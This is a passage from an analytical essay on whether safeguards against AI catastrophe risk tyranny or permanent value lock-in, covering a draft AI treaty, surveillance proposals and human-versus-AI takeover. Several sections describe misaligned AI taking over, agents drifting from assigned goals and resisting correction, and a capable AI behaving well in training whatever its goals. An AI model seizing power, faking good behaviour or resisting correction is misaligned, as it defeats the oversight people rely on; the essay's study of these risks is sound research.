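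His main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so governments can limit the spread of bombs by guarding a few materials and factories. In the imagined history, anyone could make a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they could not collect all the world's glass. Deterrence would not stop the few people willing to destroy a city whatever happened to them.

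The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
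- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would give only partial protection, and that the remaining options are much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance among them. To show what the policing could involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI systems would analyse the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

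Bostrom acknowledges that such a surveillance system could help despots survive rebellions and let a majority impose its views on everyone else, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to test an alternative. Even a system that governments build but keep switched off creates a risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack. He reaches no overall verdict. The vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and world governance, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, at first treated the surveillance system as his plan, but its author later conceded that it was not.

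The death of 15% of the world's population would count as devastation under the hypothesis, and so would the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. A society that accepted a permanent police state to prevent such a disaster might avoid a temporary catastrophe by causing an existential one. The case for such drastic measures is therefore much stronger when the threat is extinction.

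Bostrom's example also shows that the second step of the tyranny argument holds when ordinary people can cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials, because preventing one then requires watching everyone. With real nuclear weapons, inspectors can watch the materials instead. The most capable AI systems are more like real nuclear weapons because training them still takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the tyranny argument depends on that requirement going away.

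### Why cheaper AI could mean stricter enforcement

Critics of a long AI pause argued in 2023 that training a given AI system will become cheaper. The price of computing power has historically halved every two to three years, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost of training a given system falls by about three-quarters a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years.

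Meanwhile, each country would have a growing reason to break the ban. The critics compare this to being a tax haven. Tax havens survive because they gain so much, even though most governments would like to be rid of them. A country that built advanced AI while others held back might gain far more. The critics infer that a ban would need something like a world government to last more than a few decades, and that government might have to fight countries that refused to join. Stopping algorithmic progress would also mean policing the exchange of ideas.

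They also doubt that a temporary pause would stay temporary. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so if ending the pause required proof, it might never end. The longer it lasted, the more computing power would be available when it ended, and the more governments would fear ending it.

This argument combines the objections that a worldwide ban is nearly impossible to maintain and that maintaining one would produce a tyranny. Both can be true, but the first lowers the risk raised by the second. The risk of tyranny through a successful ban is $d \times q$, where $d$ is the chance that the ban holds and $q$ is the chance that it then leads to tyranny. A critic who gives a ban a 5% chance of holding and a 40% chance of then producing tyranny should put only 2% on tyranny by this path. For her, the main danger of attempting a ban is the damage a failed attempt might do.

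Governments do not always respond to weak enforcement with more surveillance. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because governments could not reliably detect them. Governments might likewise narrow an AI ban, or let it lapse, if it became too intrusive. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades without creating a police state, although cloning offers far less profit and military power than AI.

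### What the draft treaty would monitor

We can test this argument against the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. It measures training in computing operations and chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
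| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Chip clusters up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed outside monitored sites |
| Larger clusters | Only in declared sites under continuous monitoring |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

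Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect very few private individuals. Sixteen chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who wanted to train a banned model faster would have to assemble a cluster large enough to come under the monitoring rules.

Better algorithms would steadily defeat this arrangement. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a job for 16 chips needs only one after

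$$t = \frac{\ln 16}{\ln 3} \approx 2.5\ \text{years}.$$

After five years, work that once took 16 H100 chips needs a sixteenth of one, which is within the range of a gaming graphics card. If the trend has continued since the draft came out, about five chips can already do what 16 could do then. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit until it covered home computers, as critics of a pause predict.

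Scher and colleagues would ban research to prevent this. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 10% a year, the number of chips needed would take about 29 years to fall from 16 to one. A secret breakthrough could shorten that time considerably. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another improvement of that size would cut the number of chips needed from 16 to about two. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would be an even greater problem.

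The research ban requires monitoring people, although far fewer than in Bostrom's example. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. If there were 50,000 such researchers, they would make up about one in 160,000 people worldwide. The ban is still a serious restriction, because it limits what scientists may investigate and share, and the treaty's authorities could extend it to other approaches to AI.

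The treaty also works only if it starts early enough. Once someone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, controlling new training is no longer enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of existing systems would take more invasive measures. A late treaty would therefore probably be more intrusive.

### Who could abuse the treaty's powers

At first, the treaty's Executive Council would have only two members, the United States and China. It would need consensus for any new decision, and either member could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten the limits on training, chips or research immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The head would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss them.

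These rules make it hard for one government to turn the inspectors against the other. They protect everyone else much less, since other countries could join the Council's debates only by invitation and would have no vote. If both governments wanted to suppress dissent, they could use the system together to do it. Caplan warns that a few totalitarian states could be almost as stable as one, because none of them would make the others look bad.

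The veto could also make the treaty hard to end. The treaty has no fixed end date and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. If relaxing a limit requires consensus, one government could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it had been behind in the technological race when the restrictions began.

If a tyrant gained control, the treaty might also fail to prevent an AI catastrophe. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin also built nuclear weapons remarkably quickly once he made them a priority. A tyrant who controlled the world's chips might miss a secret AI project, or start one. In the risk calculation, capture could raise the remaining risk $r$ as well as the new risk $q$.

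### Whether tyranny is more likely without a treaty

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than their treaty does. Without the treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps with government help. If the system did what its makers wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and few mechanisms could stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give governments time to create such mechanisms.

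The reply shows that inspectors and chip registers alone do not establish that the treaty makes tyranny more likely. But Scher and colleagues give no probabilities for either side, and their claim that the difference is large depends on three further judgements.

The reply that a treaty could also prevent tyranny, by stopping a small group from ruling through a superintelligence, depends on whether anyone solves alignment. A group can rule this way only if the system obeys it, and Scher and colleagues do not think developers are on track to achieve this in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first superintelligence obeys its makers, and that half of such cases end in tyranny. The risk of tyranny from this source is then 10%, and it rises to 40% if the chance of obedience is 80%. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who think alignment is easy, but they have the least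 reason to want the treaty as protection against a takeover by AI.

The argument also depends on how long a leading developer would stay ahead. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one country subdue the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were only about six months behind American ones, which seems to support him. But they also expect that AI may automate AI research and produce vastly better systems within months or a few years. If so, a six-month lead might be enough for one country to subdue the rest.

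The third judgement concerns what happens when the treaty ends. If governments have not used the time to distribute power more safely, the treaty will only have delayed the risk that a small group uses superintelligence to seize control. Scher and colleagues suggest a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI as one condition for lifting the restrictions. Such a project would need strong checks of its own, because it would put the technology in fewer hands.

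Even if all three judgements favour the treaty, the reply compares it only with the present course. Governments could choose something between the two, such as slower development under public scrutiny, which might carry a lower risk of tyranny than either. Bostrom and Caplan had a similar disagreement about world government. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does, while Caplan feared that it would leave no free countries that might rescue people if it went wrong.

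### Ways to make coordination less dangerous

Scher and colleagues propose three safeguards against abuse: authorities with narrow powers, control shared among several countries, and transparency. Their numerical limits help keep the powers narrow, because an official has less room to reinterpret a limit of 16 chips than a ban on "dangerous AI". Other parts of the draft are looser. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad.

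Inspectors can also monitor chips instead of people. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and materials. An AI inspectorate could work similarly as long as dangerous systems required large clusters. Private data centres could stay private, and inspectors could not take data away from a training site.

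Devices built into the chips might eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reasonably secure versions would take two to five years to develop. The devices could reveal whether a chip was training a new model without exposing anything else. But the draft also allows devices that let the Council switch chips off remotely. If the Council could shut down data centres around the world, it would have great power over every economy that relied on AI.

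Bostrom suggests a partial remedy he calls structured transparency. Several independent groups would have to consent before a surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This protects people only while the groups remain independent, because a government that controlled them all could give every consent itself.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan called *AI 2040*. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and distribute power among more companies and countries. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the plan's central mechanism is an agreement that the United States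 and China will let each other see all their AI research.

Letting open research continue slowly could require less surveillance than the MIRI treaty. Under a complete halt, a secret project can overtake everyone else, so Scher and colleagues insist that nobody must break out even once. If open research continues, a small secret project has to catch up with a much larger rival that is also advancing, so inspectors can safely miss a few chips. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to gain a decisive advantage in secret. The drawback is that capabilities keep growing, and wider access gives more people the chance to misuse them.

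The plan is less clear about who makes decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a largely sympathetic critique of its transparency measures, objects that the deal has no decision procedures. Without them, it is unclear who may overrule a government that wants to move faster or remove officials who abuse their position. Transparency would not be enough if the people in charge ignored what it revealed, and the plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer too much to the companies they oversee.

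Some of the technology that would make cheating harder could also make a tyranny last. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that the deal becomes more stable once human lie detection works well, because anyone who refuses a test needs an excuse. Reliable tests could spare researchers much other surveillance, but they would also give a dictator one of the tools that Caplan warned about, a way to find out which possible successors secretly doubt the regime.

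## The argument that stabilising the world would fix its values in place

A global order could do permanent harm without becoming a tyranny. A single authority might end the AI race, keep the peace and sincerely try to govern well. But like the world government that Caplan feared, it would have no rival whose success could show people their mistakes. Extremists could not overthrow it and seize its weapons, but reformers could not overthrow it to correct its founders' errors either. If such an authority had taken charge of the world in 1700, it might have made slavery permanent.

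### How AI could keep an institution's goals unchanged

Many past rulers wanted to fix the future in place and could not. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the obstacles. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution with such AI could pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years.

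The institution would need a detailed record of its goals. Written texts are a poor record, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An AI system could spend years learning from the founders how they would apply their principles to difficult cases. The institution could then store the system and consult it whenever a new question came up.

Digital storage can be almost free of errors. A simple method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version found in most of them. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that most are damaged is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread copies around the world. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then erase its goals.

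An institution also needs someone to carry out its goals. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but the institution could instead use AI systems that it had tested in many simulated situations and whose internal workings it could inspect. These systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and what they learned might change their goals. Error correction cannot prevent this, because it only protects data from damage. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting the systems to a tested state. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer.

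If an argument kept changing the AI systems' views, a cautious institution could stop them from encountering it. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy and technological progress. A procedure that removes corrupted values in this way would also remove moral discoveries, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could prevent both corruption and moral discovery.

The last step is to remove the usual causes of political change:

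| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Death of leaders | The Soviet Union and China changed course after their tyrants died | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |
| Foreign pressure | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
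| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Major inventions would eventually run out, and a dominant institution could control them before then |

Removing only one of these causes might have little effect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

### What the argument does not claim

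Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but mostly leave aside how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought. They also allow that values might settle by default, without a deliberate plan, once technology matures, people stop ageing and AI can serve any goal equally well.

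They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a completely stagnant society would be enough. They think a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, unless it meets aliens.

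The argument applies more strongly to some safeguards than to others, because it assumes an institution that dominates the world and has AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials. A treaty that halts AI well below human level and leaves national governments in place would create neither. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that weaker AI might be enough for lock-in, but the risk should still be lower under such a treaty than under a single authority that develops advanced AI for itself.

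An authority of that kind would also have an easier alignment problem than today's developers. It could ban competing systems, so its own AI could be slow and expensive and would not need to exceed human ability. The conditions that make an AI takeover less likely could therefore make lock-in easier, lowering the remaining risk $r$ but raising the new risk $q$.

### How a short period of control can become a long one

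In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely. He describes several technologies that would give people more control over the future. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and rulers could live indefinitely. People could choose the preferences of the next generation, or make their own beliefs impossible to change. Mature technology and concentrated power would also reduce the shocks that have upset such plans in the past.

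Some of his mechanisms could work without a world ruler. If defence becomes much easier than attack, many separate states could each keep their territory and customs forever. If parents and companies design new minds to share the morality of the day, new generations could stop bringing moral change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a similar effect. In the model, when developers give AI systems a central set of values, those values keep pulling users closer together and make subcultures less distinct, even if users have little influence on one another. If AI also helps shape society's norms, they may change more slowly.

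MacAskill also argues that people could gain permanent control without having the means for it at the start. The leaders of a world government might secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means their control could become irreversible long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

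Suppose that, after an AI-assisted attack, governments create an emergency authority whose AI systems inspect data centres, guard weapons and enforce a ban on dangerous AI. Its mandate lasts ten years, but the authority decides whether to renew it. At first it depends on human soldiers and on money from national governments. By year ten its systems have stopped several plots, and its leaders can honestly say that shutting them down would be dangerous. They renew the mandate and spend the second term replacing the soldiers with machines and securing an independent income. By the third renewal, critics can still object, but the authority no longer needs anything they control.

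Some invented numbers show why the weakening of these checks matters. Suppose the authority has a 20% chance of giving up or losing power at each renewal. If that chance never changes, it has about an 11% chance of surviving ten renewals, and over a long enough period it is practically certain to end. If it instead uses each term to halve the chance, the chance that it survives every renewal is

$$(1-0.2)(1-0.1)(1-0.05)\cdots \approx 0.65.$$

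It would then have a 65% chance of lasting until something outside the example, such as a natural disaster, destroyed it. About nine-tenths of the chance of removing it would come in the first three renewals.

Leaders could lock in values without being power-hungry. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in good values can seem morally reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. But a fascist government could use the same reasoning to guard against democracy. Leaders might instead give up power voluntarily, and MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator could.

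### Narrow aims and broad powers

A narrow aim, such as a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, leaves people free to change their religion, economy and form of government. Permanent rule by one group or doctrine is a broader aim, because it fixes who will decide all such questions. Mistakes also matter less when the aim is narrow. Finnveden and colleagues note that AI systems enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge some borderline cases, as long as they stopped flagrant violations and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

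But enforcing even a narrow aim forever, such as a ban on weapons, may require broad powers. The enforcer would have to prevent anyone from building a force strong enough to defeat it. It might also have to restrict space travel, because people who left could build a rival civilisation beyond its reach. It might suppress ideas that made its AI systems unreliable, and hold back AI research if better AI could outwit those systems.

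An estimate of lock-in risk should therefore depend more on an order's powers than on its stated purpose. If many governments with separate armies enforce a weapons ban, none of them can easily use it for another purpose, but if a single AI-run force enforces it, anyone who gains control of that force can use it to impose a doctrine.

### Reasons to doubt that lock-in would last

Current AI systems do not hold their goals perfectly. In *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), AI agents managed investments in a simulated stock market while messages and news pushed them towards a different goal. All the agents showed some tendency to drift from their original goal over long periods. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from a weaker agent that had already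 drifted, several adopted its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests.

These results support resetting AI systems, because the drift came from the record of earlier work that the models inherited. They also suggest that handing control from one system to the next could be risky. But a trading simulation is weak evidence about systems designed to stay stable for centuries. Menon and colleagues add that agents which resist drift may also resist correction, which is the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

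If the AI systems running a bad world order drifted from their original goals, their new goals would not necessarily be better for people. The drift might lead to the AI takeover that the order was created to prevent.

Past claims of permanence also have a poor record. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming societies in which large empires did not last correspondingly longer than small states. Few rivals could conquer them, but the largest all collapsed from within after population growth used up the opportunities open to their elites. An order run by AI might not depend on a human elite, so this cause of collapse might not apply.

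In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most past causes of change, including death, poor information and natural disasters, but that competition between societies is more likely to survive. He says he is far from confident in this reasoning. A single global order would aim to end that competition too. History gives good reason to doubt any particular prediction of permanence, but less reason to dismiss the danger, because no past ruler had loyal machines or governed the whole world.

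### Good lock-in and the cost of refusing

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some features of the world, such as basic human rights, may be worth making permanent. They also argue that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would protect a way of making decisions without fixing the decisions themselves. It would still need many of the tools that fixing the decisions would require, and people would have to agree on who may vote and what counts as reflection.

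Refusing to stabilise the world also has risks. Karnofsky observes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. If the chance of a bad lock-in were 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 63% after a thousand years. Keeping every option open indefinitely could therefore let the first group that decides to close them determine the outcome.

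Waiting can also rule out an agreement that everyone would have accepted earlier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining total dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If both countries value each tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1} = 100$ units. An agreement to split the resources would give each of them 5,000. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little reason to agree.

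Such an agreement would itself lock in a division of power, but it would leave two political systems instead of one. The example assumes that one country would otherwise win almost everything, and the case for an early agreement is weaker if neither country is likely to dominate. The example also does not show how either country could trust the other to keep its promise.

### Whether a temporary order can bind itself

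A common proposal is to make new institutions explicitly temporary. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major laws and institutions expire after a set period, for example 20 years, unless people renew them. Since AI could make 20 years a very long time, the limit could instead depend on how much computing has taken place. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

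Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, shows that a temporary arrangement can work. It began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. However, nobody could have used Intelsat's satellites to take over the world, so its members had much less reason to hold on to power.

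Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies the idea to the first AGI project, which might become a world government in practice. It favours an interim arrangement in which several democratic countries each hold a fixed share of the votes. Without fixed shares, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

Anyone setting up a temporary order needs some idea of what should follow it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a society on course for a near-best future, even though its members do not yet know what that future is. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe, keep many options open and help people reflect on their values. It would also need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements, so even viatopia involves some lock-in.

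MacAskill thinks humanity could get there in small steps. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he suggests that the leading country could pause frontier AI for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. A world convention could likewise adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. A reader, Jacob Watts, objected that a series of longer and longer agreements might itself be a gradual slide into lock-in. Outsiders can't tell from the steps alone whether the leaders want time to think or time to entrench themselves. The important difference is whether other people can still refuse the next extension.

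Presidential term limits provide some evidence about whether people in power honour a promise to leave. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2019) covers attempts to get around these limits since 2000, using a survey of 234 incumbents in 106 countries. At least a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and none did so by ignoring the constitution. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, about two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. Courts mostly approved them, and Versteeg and colleagues suggest that broad resistance movements might be more effective at stopping them.

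Term limits work much better in consolidated democracies, where *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) found that leaders usually respect them. This suggests that a temporary authority is most likely to end on time if people outside it can force it to. They would have less power over an emergency authority that used AI for enforcement, because it would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

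The authority could try to bind itself by programming its enforcement systems to shut down on a fixed date. Outsiders would then have to verify that the systems would shut down and that nobody could secretly reprogram them. But if nobody could cancel the shutdown, it would happen even during an attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could enforce treaties indefinitely even if every party came to regret them, and an unchangeable expiry date carries a similar risk.

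Fixed terms have another weakness. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that whichever party is stronger at renegotiation will get a better deal, so rivals may start to race as the deadline approaches. This could make the last years of a temporary AI treaty its most dangerous.

Dividing control over renewals is more promising. Suppose three independent bodies must all approve each renewal of the emergency authority, and each has a constant 20% chance of refusing. The authority has about a 51% chance of surviving one renewal and a 0.1% chance of surviving ten. If one coalition controls all three bodies, those chances rise to 80% and 11%, or higher if the coalition weakens the remaining checks. Each body therefore needs its own control over something essential, such as money, computing power or the keys to the enforcement systems.

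However, the bodies might end the authority while dangerous AI is still a threat. In the risk calculation, divided control lowers $q$, the chance of permanent harm from the order, but also lowers $d$, the chance that the order lasts as long as it is needed.

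## Whether lasting human tyranny would be worse than a misaligned AI takeover

The severity weight $w$ in the scoring formula partly determines how heavily the risk of tyranny counts against a safeguard. For a safeguard that reduces the risk of a misaligned AI takeover but creates a risk of lasting human tyranny, a weight above 1 means that the tyranny would be worse.

### Davidson's case against human rulers

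Tom Davidson questions the assumption that any human ruler would be better than a hostile machine in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which first appeared in January 2025. He asks whether a person using AI to take over the world would lead to a worse result than the AI itself taking over.

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. People fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness and cruelty were often rewarded during human evolution and sometimes still are within a person's lifetime. AI developers can try to avoid rewarding such behaviour. They train today's systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson therefore expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

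But people who seize power are not typical, and Davidson expects a world dictator to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a person might hurt others out of sadism or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would probably have neither motive. An AI able to take over would also be extremely capable, so it would be less likely to cause a disaster by mistake, such as by mishandling a threat. Davidson thinks this advantage in capability matters a great deal, although he accepts that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well.

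He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, but he gives several reasons for doubt. Developers are running out of internet text, so future systems may do most of their training on tasks that software can score, such as programming. This rewards steady progress and efficient use of resources, and has little to do with kindness. An AI with those drives might use the future for something almost worthless to people. Human tyrants often do terrible things to gain or keep power, so one whose position was completely secure might behave better.

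The good behaviour of today's AI systems is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader pointed out that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward. Another noted that language models have nothing of their own to gain or lose when researchers test them in games about sharing and cooperation.

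### How much a takeover reveals about values

Davidson recognises that a takeover is evidence about the values of whoever carries it out, and that this could reverse his ranking. People know roughly how much human values vary. Most people want things like friendship, pleasure and games, although some also want awful things. Nobody knows what a future AI will value, so the range of possibilities is much wider. If only those with bad values take over, an AI that does so may have far worse values than a person who does.

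To see how this works, give every possible ruler a score for how well they would use power. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve for people and for AI systems, and that anyone with a score below 30 would seize power if they could. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of spread), the average score below a cutoff $c$ is

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma},$$

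where $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the area under it to the left of $a$.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 30 |
| Share with a score below 30 | 2.3% | 16% |
| Average score of that share | 26 | 14 |

An AI that takes over is, on average, much worse than a person who does, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

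Davidson replies that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws, property and human control, and only partly on its long-run goals, so a cutoff on values is the wrong model. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent aims.

To allow for this, suppose that the same shares of people and AI systems would seize power, but that which ones do depends on their ruthlessness, a separate trait that has a correlation of $\rho$ with bad values. The average score of those who take over is then $50 - 23.7\rho$ for people and $60 - 45.8\rho$ for AI systems. If $\rho$ is 1, the averages are the ones in the table. If $\rho$ is below about 0.45, AI systems are the better rulers on average. The correlation could also differ between the two groups. If it is 0.8 for people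 and 0.2 for AI systems, the averages are 31 and 51, and Davidson's ranking holds comfortably.

The link between an AI's values and its obedience may depend on how hard alignment is. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson's argument is correct if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both the chance of a takeover and the values of the AI that takes over. He expects developers to rely more on training that rewards results, which he thinks will make alignment much harder.

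This counts against Davidson's ranking, because the two kinds of takeover would tend to happen in different circumstances. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people can use an AI to dominate others only if it is sufficiently aligned with their goals. Human takeovers would therefore be more common where alignment is easy, and AI takeovers where it is hard. An AI that takes over is more likely to be one whose developers also failed to control its values.

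### Whether humanity could recover

An AI takeover might be worse than lasting human tyranny because people could eventually overthrow a tyrant but could not reverse extinction. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive most dangers of AI, including police-state oppression, and that an AI takeover would be harder to reverse. Several of Davidson's readers similarly argued that human rulers are mortal, can change their minds and usually want other people to exist. Their successors might also be better.

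Some tyrannies might leave no such hope. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. Civilisation survives in such a dystopia, but in a terrible form with little or no value. An "enforced" dystopia is one that most people don't want but cannot escape, such as a worldwide totalitarian state.

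Ord sets a looser test than Bostrom, who requires permanence. In a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he explains that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting for millions of years or being impossible to escape. It qualifies if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, for example by leaving people far more likely to die out than to flourish when it ends. A dystopia that leaves those chances intact is a dark age. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a successful revolution against a global regime might remain possible but be so unlikely that humanity had still lost most of the expected value of its future.

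Advanced AI could make a revolution against a human tyranny very unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that if machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. When a reader told Davidson that humanity could recover more easily from a human takeover, he asked why, since the ruler would ask a superintelligence how to secure power. The reader answered that even then, a person could die or be persuaded more easily than a superintelligence could.

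A ruler might also come to regret earlier choices. 80,000 Hours says that rulers who cared about finding out what is right could encourage more moral reflection than would otherwise happen, but warns that they might instead impose their current beliefs. Few people today would want the moral views of the Romans or the Victorians to have become permanent.

The dictator Davidson describes has a superintelligence, but a tyrant who took control of a treaty that had halted AI would still depend on soldiers and officials, at least at first, so people would have a better chance of ending the regime. Davidson's argument about character may also apply less strongly, because an official who refuses to give up emergency powers isn't necessarily as ruthless as someone who sets out to conquer the world.

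An analyst should count this hope of recovery only once. If the new risk $q$ includes only regimes that destroy humanity's long-term prospects, the chance of recovery has already made $q$ smaller and should not also lower $w$. If $q$ includes every world dictatorship, the chance of recovery should lower $w$ instead. For example, if humanity recovered from 60% of such dictatorships with little lasting harm, the average weight would be about 40% of the weight for an unrecoverable one.

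### How many people would survive, and in what condition

A misaligned AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such a takeover would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and that, on average, about half of the people now alive would die. He stresses that the subject is very speculative.

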